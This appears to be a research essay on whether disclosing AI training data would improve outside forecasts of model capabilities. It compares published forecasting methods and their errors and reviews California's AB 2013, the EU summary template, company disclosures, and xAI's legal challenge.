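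This makes it hard to say what a model's training data is. Someone could read every document in Olmo 3's data, including R1's answers, and still not know which problems R1 was trained on. Part of the explanation for Olmo 3's abilities is therefore in DeepSeek's records.

Synthetic documents can also be hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning environments. A developer can ask a model to repair a faulty program many times, run tests on each attempt, and keep only the repairs that pass. The developer can then use these repairs as documents for midtraining another model. But reinforcement learning also uses problems, a grader and model-written answers, so one company might report this material as synthetic text while another reports it as an environment.

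The amount of synthetic text also doesn't indicate how much information it contains. When von Werra asked Claude for four short stories about historical events, three were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Developers get more variety by giving the model a source to work from, such as a Wikipedia article. But if a model rewrites one article in 10 ways, a fact in that article appears in 10 more documents, and the corpus still contains nothing new. Researchers measured the relation between frequency and recall on ordinary web text, and it may not hold for such copies.

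Distillation makes the spread of a new ability easier to forecast. Once a company offers a model with that ability to the public, competitors can train on the model's answers, so other models will probably gain the ability soon, whatever their developers disclose. Von Werra therefore expects open and closed models to end up at roughly the same level.

The same technique can also hide the cause of a surprise. Von Werra writes that developers train large models they never release, because running them for customers would cost too much, and use them to write training text for smaller ones. A small public model could then perform well above the trend because of a large model that outsiders have never tested.

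## Judging whether disclosure would improve outside forecasts

Forecasters already have methods that need no information about training data. Disclosure would help them only if it corrected errors that those methods make.

### How outsiders forecast now

Most forecasting methods start from a model's release date or an estimate of the computing power used to train it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six of these methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly from the date or computing power. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers and models are rated much like chess players, or a single number that summarises the model's results on many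 benchmarks.

The researchers divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the scores of the best models in the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error in percentage points across six benchmarks.

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through the Chatbot Arena rating | Through the benchmark summary |
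|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting methods start from a model's release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. It must also reflect the usual improvement in training data. The ranking of the methods is uncertain, though, because few models were the best available when they were released.

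For their own forecast, the researchers used the date and the Chatbot Arena rating. Developers no longer publish the computing power of most leading models, but nearly all of those models have a rating. The method has two steps:

R = c·t + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·R + b)))

R is the rating of the best model at time t, and a, b, c and d are constants fitted to past models. The first equation is a straight line, and the second is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%.

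Suppose the best rating is 1300 in February 2025 and rises by 10 points a month, so it reaches 1410 in January 2026. If a is 0.012 and b is −15.11, the curve gives a score of 62% in February 2025 and 86% in January 2026. These constants are invented, but they give a result close to the real forecast.

### How the February 2025 forecast turned out

The researchers made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. One assumed a simple agent program, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, and the other assumed the best programs on public leaderboards. The choice of program already made a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple program and 62.2% with the best public one.

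The paper's introduction gives early 2026 forecasts of 55% with the simple program and 85% with the best, while its results section gives 54% and 87%. The paper also forecasts scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and RE-Bench, a machine learning research benchmark on which a human expert scores 1.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best program | 85–87% | 80.9% |
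| SWE-bench Verified, simple program | 54–55% | 77.8% |
| Cybench, best program | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The best-program forecast for SWE-bench Verified was close, 4 to 6 points too high. It put a 90% score at around March 2026, and There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 87.6% in mid-April. The other three forecasts were much too low. The 77.8% score is from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, which lists February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.5 with a minimal program. That program differs from the researchers' own, but the difference is unlikely to explain a 23-point miss. The researchers expected models with a simple program to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows a model at 97% with a minimal program by September 1, 2026.

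Undisclosed training could explain much of this miss. If developers trained models to repair software using basic tools, the models would need less help from an elaborate program. But the researchers had also warned that their method ignored models that reason at length before answering, and anyone could see that such models were coming.

The agent program also causes errors that data disclosure would not remove. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers a similar benchmark, reports that changing the program moved scores by anywhere from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 points for GPT-5.

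Faults in the benchmark affected the result too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers stop using it. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly might still score only about 84%. The later score of 97% suggests that models have learned what the faulty tests require, possibly because their training data included the solutions, which OpenAI also complains about. A forecaster would have benefited from knowing about both the leaks and the faulty tests.

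Forecasts based on public information seem to fail most often in mathematics. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of computing power, then checked whether this ceiling held for later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, the ceiling kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% among the earliest models to 94% among the latest, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of both increases is due to longer training, since these comparisons hold only the number of parameters constant.

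### Vincent's argument and the closest test of it

In *Two natural allies of a "Data Transparency" agenda*, Vincent argues that detailed documentation of every leading model's datasets would greatly improve forecasts of progress in particular fields. He also expects the measurement of capabilities to benefit "massively overnight", but he tests neither claim.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, come closest to testing whether disclosure would improve outside forecasts. They collected facts about 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, including the shares of web text, code, books and academic writing in the training data. They trained one statistical model to predict benchmark scores from the number of parameters and training tokens alone, and a second that also used facts about the data and architecture. The second model's average error was lower on every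 benchmark, by 3% to 28%.

The share explained is defined using squared errors, which the paper does not report. The last column below estimates the reduction in squared error by assuming that all errors on a benchmark shrank by the same proportion.

| Benchmark | Average error from size alone | Average error with extra facts | Estimated fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 9.51 | 6.85 | 48% |
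| GSM8K | 6.04 | 5.10 | 29% |
| HumanEval | 8.08 | 6.93 | 26% |
| MMLU (five worked examples) | 3.97 | 3.54 | 20% |
| MathQA (Brier score × 100) | 2.83 | 2.75 | 6% |

This supports a moderate version of Vincent's claim. A rough description of the training data reduces prediction error, but most of the error remains. The share of code in the data was among the most useful facts. Models trained on a larger share of code tended to score better on programming tests, but above about 20–25%, more code also went with worse scores on language tests.

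The figures could overestimate what data disclosure would add. Some of the extra facts concern architecture, though these mattered less. The researchers also selected the facts that most reduced the error on these same models, and they predicted some models from others of the same period, which is easier than predicting next year's models from this year's. But the figures could also be too low, because the categories were very broad and the study left out post-training. A detailed account of post-training might help much more.

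Disclosure would also add less if outsiders could recover the data mix themselves. Many of the 92 models had incomplete documentation, so Liu and colleagues had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 documents from an almost empty prompt, the method Greenblatt used to look for chess. For models whose real mix they knew, the share of web text in the samples correlated with the true share at 0.92. The method works only for models that accept such a prompt.

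### Forecasts by people who have the data

If developers, who know all their own data, still make large forecasting errors, outsiders with the same data probably would too.

The best-known insider forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, with at most a thousandth of its computing power, and extended their results to predict how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The formula was

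−average(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, and α and k are fitted constants. With invented values of 0.7 for α and 0.2 for k, a model with a thousandth of the computing power would have a typical pass rate of about 6%, and GPT-4 one of about 50%.

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and OpenAI describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The report doesn't quantify the prediction errors. OpenAI also says that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones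 until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions*, an outsider reviews a similar forecast they made a month before GPT-4's release. They predicted 79.4% on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. They had also underestimated GPT-4's computing power by a factor of about four, so the 7-point error can't all be due to missing information about the data. The forecast used computing power to predict loss, then used loss to predict the MMLU score. The predicted loss was 1.87, while GPT-4's actual score corresponds to a loss of 1.85 under the same method, so an error of about 1% in the loss meant an error of 7 points on the test. The two forecasts concern different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of inside information.

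OpenAI's success may also be unusual. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of models trained on known, public text. Only 18 (39%) followed a clean trend as the loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, went up and then down, got worse with scale, or showed no trend.

Small choices in study design could change the results. On one conversational question-answering test, one corpus looked better when the researchers measured loss on web pages, and a different corpus looked better when they measured it on computer code. Another test showed a clean trend in one study but not in a second, which offered fewer answer choices. The researchers knew the training data but still couldn't tell from it which tasks would show clean trends.

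However, a task can be predictable without following the simple kind of curve that Lourie and colleagues looked for. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the training histories of open models to predict how scores will develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. The network needs a model's earlier scores and losses, which developers have during training but outsiders usually lack.

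The gap in computing power between the target model and the models used to forecast it also matters. In one set of tests, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts from computing power were useful only when they included models within a factor of about 100 of the target.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain why small experiments often mislead. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but with 256 combinations the law was accurate. Extending it about tenfold worked, but small errors grew quickly beyond that.

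A more serious problem for Vincent's argument, from the same paper, is that models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities, as in the Llama and Mamba experiments. Small experiments therefore have limited power to predict the results of a large run when the data changes. An outsider who received two companies' corpora would face the same limit.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, offer a partial solution. Their method measures how well a model predicts each next token in a worked solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps. The researchers took small models, some with only 4 million parameters, that another team had trained on 25 different corpora, and used this measure to predict which corpora would be best for a one-billion-parameter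 model. They ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly, with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's computing power. If developers published their corpora, outsiders could run the same comparison with little computing power and learn which corpus was better, though not by how many points.

Patel and colleagues also used the method to forecast the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and predicted its scores on ten tests after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 for forecasts from computing power and 5.9 for forecasts from loss. The sum of squared errors over the ten tests was about 77% lower than for the forecasts from computing power. The improvement came from access to copies of the model saved during training. The method did not require the list of training documents, although the Allen Institute had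 published it. The evidence covers one model and fairly simple tests, with no agent tasks.

### Why insiders' errors are an imperfect limit

As a rough rule, outsiders with full data disclosure should not expect to beat the developer's own forecasts. With only the data, they would usually do worse, because developers can also run hundreds of small experiments, test the model while it trains and change the plan if the results disappoint.

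Published insider forecasts may also make the limit look better than it is, because companies have little reason to publish failed predictions. OpenAI's forecast excluded the hardest problems and assumed that small and large models shared a training method, but many surprises come from a change of method.

But outsiders could sometimes forecast better than any one insider. The best score next June, for example, depends on the plans of every leading company, and each company knows only its own. A forecaster with documents from all of them could see that three companies were expanding the same kind of training. Outsiders also have less reason to be optimistic about a company's products. In Todd's scoring, company leaders were more accurate than outside groups but slightly too optimistic.

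### Advance notice

If a developer publishes its training data on release day, outsiders can use it to explain a surprise but not to prevent one, because the model's main scores usually appear the same day. To forecast those scores, they need to know beforehand what the developer plans to train on, or at least what it has already used.

The gap between the end of training and release can be long enough for disclosure to matter. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. If OpenAI had described the training data in August, outsiders would have had seven months to revise their forecasts. Even that would be too late for forecasts made two years ahead, when the developer may not yet have chosen the data.

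Disclosure at release still has some predictive value. It can suggest how a model will do on tests nobody has run, which would help evaluators decide what to check first. It also builds a record of which data produced which scores. Forecasters could apply that record to the next model, but they would still have to guess how its data will differ.

A developer could instead publish its forecasts and keep the data private. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before large training runs begin, and hoped others would do the same. Such forecasts would give outsiders much of the benefit of inside knowledge, provided the company published them before the results and later reported which ones proved wrong.

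Forecasts of a model's score might improve if forecasters knew in advance that it had practiced the task. For example, a curve fitted to older models might predict that a new model will score 40% on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The new model, which its developer has trained on similar exercises, might then score 59%. The 19-point gap matches the average advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo's team measured for newer models.

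Three forecasters use the same curve. The first doesn't consider practice. The second has read that practice is becoming common and thinks there is a 50% chance that this developer has used it. The third knows that the developer has used it. To estimate the effect, the second and third fine-tune an older open model on similar exercises and see a gain of 22 points, about what the team found.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Error | Squared error |
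|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores practice | 40% | 19 points too low | 361 |
| Thinks practice is 50% likely | 51% | 8 points too low | 64 |
| Knows about practice | 62% | 3 points too high | 9 |

The third forecaster avoids nearly all of the 19-point error, but the second has already removed 82% of the squared error without any secret information. Disclosure therefore helps much more if a forecaster hasn't already thought about practice. It would still help the second forecaster if the developer had not used practice, because the model would then score 40% and the hedged forecast would be 11 points too high.

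### The facts most worth having

The evidence suggests an approximate order of value. The first two items would help most if developers gave them before release.

| Rank | Fact | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subjects and amount of practice on graded tasks, including reinforcement learning | Can move a score by 19 points or more, and public trends fail most in mathematics |
| 2 | Computing power for each stage of training, and the length of reinforcement learning | The same tasks can give very different results after longer training |
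| 3 | Contents of midtraining | A small amount of selected text can more than double a mathematics score |
| 4 | Overlap with public benchmarks | Separates leaked answers from ability |
| 5 | Broad pretraining mix, with repetition | Reduces average error modestly |
| 6 | Full list of documents | Useful for research, but expensive to turn into a forecast |

Besides facts about the data, forecasters need to know the computing power used in training to judge the data's effect. How high it should rank among disclosures is debatable, because release dates were better predictors than computing power in Pimpale's best methods. A breakdown of computing power by training stage would be more informative than the single total those methods used.

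The full list of training documents ranks last for forecasting, even though it contains most of the other facts about data. A forecaster could spend months searching trillions of tokens and still not know how long the model had practised during training. The list would also add little to forecasts of factual recall, because public corpora already give a good idea of which facts are common. The ranking would be different for someone investigating copyright or dangerous knowledge, because a single source can matter in those cases.

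### An experiment that would measure the share explained

A direct test would need several developers to give a neutral organisation confidential descriptions of models still in training. Suppose the descriptions cover 20 models, and the organisation chooses 30 tests, including some it wrote itself and kept private. It fixes the agent program and the computing power per answer in advance, so differences in testing aren't mistaken for effects of training data.

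The organisation then recruits forecasters and gives each of them one of four packets for each model, chosen at random:

1. Public information only.
2. Public information and the computing power for each stage.
3. The same, with a one-page description of the pretraining mix.
4. The same, with the contents of midtraining and the subjects and amount of graded practice.

Every forecaster should first study the same packets for a set of older models, along with those models' scores. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure how unfamiliar people are with data descriptions. The forecasters then submit a probability distribution for each test before anyone sees the results.

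The share explained by data is the proportional fall in average squared error from the second packet to the fourth. If the average squared error were 200 with the second packet and 140 with the fourth, data would explain 30%. Comparing the first packet with the second would show how much of the improvement comes from computing power alone. The organisation could repeat the forecasts at the start of training, at the end and on release day to measure how much earlier notice helps.

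Running 30 tests on each of 20 models gives 600 results, but the errors on tests of the same model tend to go in the same direction. If the errors on any two tests of one model have a correlation of 0.5, the 600 results are about as informative as 39 independent ones (600 / (1 + 29 × 0.5)). Adding models would therefore help much more than adding tests. Companies that agreed to take part might also be those with the least unusual data.

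Researchers could start with an easier version that needs no company's permission. Using the database that Liu and colleagues built, they could fit the statistical models only to releases up to 2023, then predict the 2024 releases with and without the information about training data. They could then add newer open models such as Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers have described their post-training in detail. The result would apply to small open models, but it would be a real forecast of later models from earlier ones.

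## What current disclosure rules give a forecaster

California and the European Union now require AI developers to publish descriptions of their training data. These descriptions help a forecaster only if they change a prediction, and details that confirm what most people already assume change very little. Most of what the leading companies have published is almost useless by this standard, although a few lines could improve a forecast.

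### California's law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of a generative AI system's training datasets on their websites before releasing the system or a substantial modification of it. The law's main requirements, in section 3111 of the California Civil Code, cover systems released since the start of 2022.

Four of the twelve required items concern legal status: whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information, and whether it contains aggregate consumer information. The other eight are the datasets' sources or owners, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, the number of data points, their types, any cleaning or processing, when the developer collected the data, when it first used the data, and whether it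 used synthetic data.

Full answers to some of these would help a forecaster. For example, the number of data points in each dataset would show the approximate mix. But the law lets developers give general ranges for these numbers, and they might not have to describe each dataset separately. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced a draft requirement for a "description of each dataset" with the high-level summary. The firm thinks one summary covering all the datasets arguably still conflicts with the law's purpose and text.

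The law's definition of training also includes testing and validation, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Benchmarks that a developer used to guide a model's training might therefore count as training data, but none of the twelve items that developers must disclose mentions benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual material. OpenAI writes that the data helps its systems understand language and the world, and that it processes the data with a variety of techniques to improve performance. A forecaster can't learn from this how any two OpenAI models differ.

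Goodwin (2026), another law firm, found that Anthropic's California statement was more structured and explained each item, but that neither company named specific datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI, which is challenging the law in court, also listed only broad groups of sources. The law sets no penalties of its own, but the article notes that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

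A company's launch announcement can be more useful than its formal documentation. Willison reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, an open-weight model, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The model has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. Multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens gives a training compute of roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which a forecaster can use in a scaling law. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's separate training data documentation.

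### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office began enforcing it on August 2, 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

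The form asks for more detail than California's law, but the Commission chose not to require the exact data mix, partly to protect trade secrets. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The top range has no upper limit, so Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range as a model trained on 100 trillion. If both models had the same number of parameters, the second would have taken more than six times as much compute to train. Maynard also objects that the ranges group very different models together, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

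Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets they used for that type of data. Smaller ones need only a general description. If a developer trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, as the Olmo 3 team did in pretraining, and all came from public datasets, the threshold would be about 177 billion. Olmo 3's whole midtraining stage used fewer tokens than that, yet more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score. A collection of chess games that supplied 1% of a model's text could also go unnamed, unless public datasets supplied less than a third of that text.

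The most promising field is a list of the websites from which the developer itself collected data. Large companies must list the 10% of domain names that supplied the most content. A chess site on that list would be a good reason to expect the model to have some skill at chess. But *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no company had listed specific websites in the 39 summaries. Most companies also failed to say which version of Common Crawl they had used. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that adds new collections over time.

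The form has no field for reinforcement learning environments. Its section on synthetic data covers training on another model's output, including AI feedback, and its section on other sources covers data that people label or create. A set of programming problems graded by software might fit under other sources, but the developer wouldn't have to disclose the number of problems or how long the model was trained on them. For licensed datasets, a developer only has to confirm that it has such agreements and tick the type of data, such as text or images.

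### What four companies disclosed

The table compares Olmo 3's open release with four EU summaries: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026); Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5; Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro; and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), as updated for Grok 4.6.

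| Model | Text tokens | Share of each kind of data | Post-training data | Reinforcement learning environments | Benchmark-related data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | More than 10 trillion | Not given | Tasks made with professionals and synthetic examples (training stage not stated) | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | More than 10 trillion | Not given | Prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning | Not given | Not given |
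| Gemini 3 Pro | Range only | Not given | Instruction, reinforcement learning and preference data | Not given | Not given |
| Grok 4.6 | More than 10 trillion | Not given | Records of work in Cursor, a coding tool | Not given | Not given |
| Olmo 3 | About 5.9 trillion in pretraining | Given | Published | About 105,000 prompts | Outsiders can search for it |

The most useful disclosure is in xAI's August update, which reports that the extra training for Grok 4.6 included anonymised Cursor workflow data. The July summary for Grok 4.5 doesn't mention Cursor. A forecaster should therefore expect Grok 4.6 to improve more at programming than at, say, recalling facts. The gain is likely to be smaller than the 14 points that Zou's team got from recordings of command-line work, because Grok 4.5 had presumably already trained on a lot of similar work. xAI doesn't say how much Cursor data it used.

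OpenAI writes that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office work. This is a reason to raise forecasts of scores on tests of such work, though probably only slightly, because outsiders already know that leading companies buy tasks from experts. OpenAI also says AI models may have written synthetic examples for purposes including "evaluation." This could mean new tests, or it could mean training examples that resemble existing tests, which would matter far more to a forecaster.

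Google reports that its private datasets from other companies cover educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. Anthropic may train on data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Many of those employees write software or do AI research, so the data could make a model better at those jobs in particular. Neither company discloses the amount of data.

OpenAI's summary also confirms that the company may train on people's Codex sessions, subject to their privacy settings. The summary doesn't identify the sessions or give dates, so it couldn't settle a question like Buckmaster's.

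The date when data collection ended is more useful in practice. OpenAI gives August 6, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, four weeks before its release. Testers who write new questions after that date can be fairly confident that the questions weren't in the training data. xAI's date is less useful because the company says it continues to refine the model on newer data.

The summaries also arrive too late for most forecasts. The law allows a company to publish on the day it puts a model on the EU market. OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra summary one day before release, Anthropic its Claude Opus 5 summary on release day, and xAI its first Grok 4.5 summary six days before release. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the market in November 2025 but dated the first version of its summary July 2, 2026.

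### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Five cover properties of the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could reproduce it.

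The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall could come from changes to the indicators and the set of companies, but some companies also stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Knowing either the computing power or the test overlap would help a forecaster more than knowing most of the facts that the new laws require.

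IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than its competitors do. But a high Index score doesn't guarantee compliance with the EU rule. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists several of IBM's Granite models among 46 models that seem to need an EU summary but for which the researchers found none.

### What an open release allows

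The same lab has graded most of the 80 summaries it found, from A+ to F, for transparency and for usefulness. The four in the table received grades between C+ and D+. The summary for Apertus 1.5, the open Swiss model, got B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. Its developers used the same form, so the form alone can't explain why the large companies' answers are so vague. The grades mainly reflect how well a summary helps people enforce their legal rights, and a summary with a high grade could still leave out everything a forecaster needs.

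With a fully open release such as Olmo 3, an outsider can check the data instead of relying on a description. They can search for benchmark questions, count how often a fact appears, see which problems the model was trained on, and train small models with and without one source to measure its effect. None of this is possible with the four commercial summaries.

Open releases can also make a vague commercial disclosure more useful. A forecaster who reads about the Cursor data knows only the likely direction of the change, but could estimate its size by training an open model on similar data. The estimate would be uncertain, because the commercial model is usually much larger and may already have learned the skill.

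### Rules written for other purposes

Neither law aims to improve forecasts. According to the law firm Jones Day, legislators wanted AB 2013 to help consumers compare AI systems and decide how much to trust them. The European Commission's first aim is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It also mentions data protection, the diversity of the data, scientific research and competition. The research aim, which includes studying a model's limitations, comes closest to forecasting. It would be unfair to fault the laws for not helping forecasters, but critics argue that they don't achieve their own aims either.

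*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with disclosure rules. First, the rules often don't require the facts needed to meet their stated goals. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their private messages is told only that the data may include personal information. Second, officials have few ways to check what companies write, because examining a trained model seldom shows whether a description of its data is accurate. Third, disclosure doesn't necessarily change what companies do or what the public understands.

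The first two problems also affect forecasters. Forecasters need amounts, but the laws mostly require categories. They also have to trust what the company discloses. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects instead that a list of a dataset's contents reveals little about why the developer chose them, and that these choices matter most for accountability. For example, outsiders don't know how companies' web crawlers decide which pages to collect first. He also thinks that documentation written afterwards makes a messy process look orderly and hides decisions that people could have challenged.

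Orr writes about accountability, but a developer's reasons for choosing its data matter for forecasting too. If a company chose its data mix by testing many candidates on a particular benchmark, a forecaster should expect a higher score on that benchmark than the list of sources alone would suggest. The EU form has no field for these reasons. Its only field about filtering covers illegal content, and the instructions exclude data selection meant to make a model more capable. Still, Orr's argument is weaker for forecasters than for people seeking accountability, because Liu and Bertsch's team improved its predictions with broad facts about data and architecture, without knowing why the developers had made their choices.

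Shen and colleagues also describe forms of access between a written summary and the full data. In one, an outsider submits a document and learns only whether it was in the training set. Researchers could use this to check a benchmark for leaked questions without seeing anything else in the corpus. It would work best for long, distinctive questions and would miss many paraphrases.

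## Weighing developers' reasons for withholding data

Developers have real reasons for publishing so little about their training data, but each reason applies much more strongly to some kinds of disclosure than to others. A forecaster needs only a few facts. The most useful are which subjects a model had graded practice in and how much it had, and a company could disclose both without naming any books or websites.

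### Competition

In GPT-4's technical report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for giving no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, the journalist James Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, about this decision. Sutskever said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He called training data "technology" and said OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

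xAI made a more detailed version of the argument when it sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the state's training data law. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company's lawyers write that developers look for good data that their competitors aren't using. Their example is legal text. Many developers would think of the federal and state courts' websites, but one that also used less obvious sites, or put together a collection of briefs on common legal questions, could build a better legal model. If xAI named its sources, competitors would quickly acquire the ones they lacked. The company claims trade secrets in its sources, the size of its datasets, and its cleaning methods, and says competitors would also value its mixture of public and private data.

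This argument fits the theory that hidden data causes capability surprises. xAI's lawyers write that the differences between companies' models depend largely on the data each company has acquired. If competitors could use a description of the data to work out why a model is good at something, a skilled forecaster could use it to predict that ability. But xAI had an interest in making its data sound valuable, so its claim is weak evidence for the theory.

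The lawyers also argued that the information would be little use to consumers. Judge Jesus Bernal found this hard to believe. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gives the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data, to judge whether the model is likely to be reliable enough. That consumer would be using training data to make a simple prediction about the model's ability.

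On March 4, 2026, Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. xAI had argued that forced disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large, or cleaned in a distinctive way.

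xAI came closer to succeeding with its free-speech argument. Courts usually apply a very strict test to laws that force a company to tell the public something, but an easier one if the speech is commercial. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech because it gives customers information about a product. The state must then show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not a likelihood. He also rejected, for now, the company's complaint that the law is too vague.

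xAI appealed. California's attorney general replied that the law requires "important factual information" that helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, and Popular AI reports that it had not published a decision by November 28. The outcome could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could nullify other transparency laws, including future ones. Such laws might have required facts that forecasters need more than they need California's summaries.

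A campaign group objects in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own trade secret. The objection doesn't fully answer xAI's lawyers, who cite a court ruling that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret.

Competitors and forecasters need different facts. A competitor wants the sources, the exact proportions and the cleaning methods. The Olmo 3 team needed more than 80 trial runs to learn which mathematics sources helped, and a competitor who saw the results could skip most of that work. A forecaster only needs to know that a developer has greatly increased its model's training in, say, legal reasoning. xAI has already published a fact of this kind when it said that Grok 4.6's extra training included records of work in Cursor, and it did so without giving competitors the records.

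Competition is therefore a good reason to withhold named sources, exact proportions and cleaning methods. It is a weaker reason to withhold the data's broad subjects and rough amounts, although disclosing these would still show competitors where a company is putting its effort.

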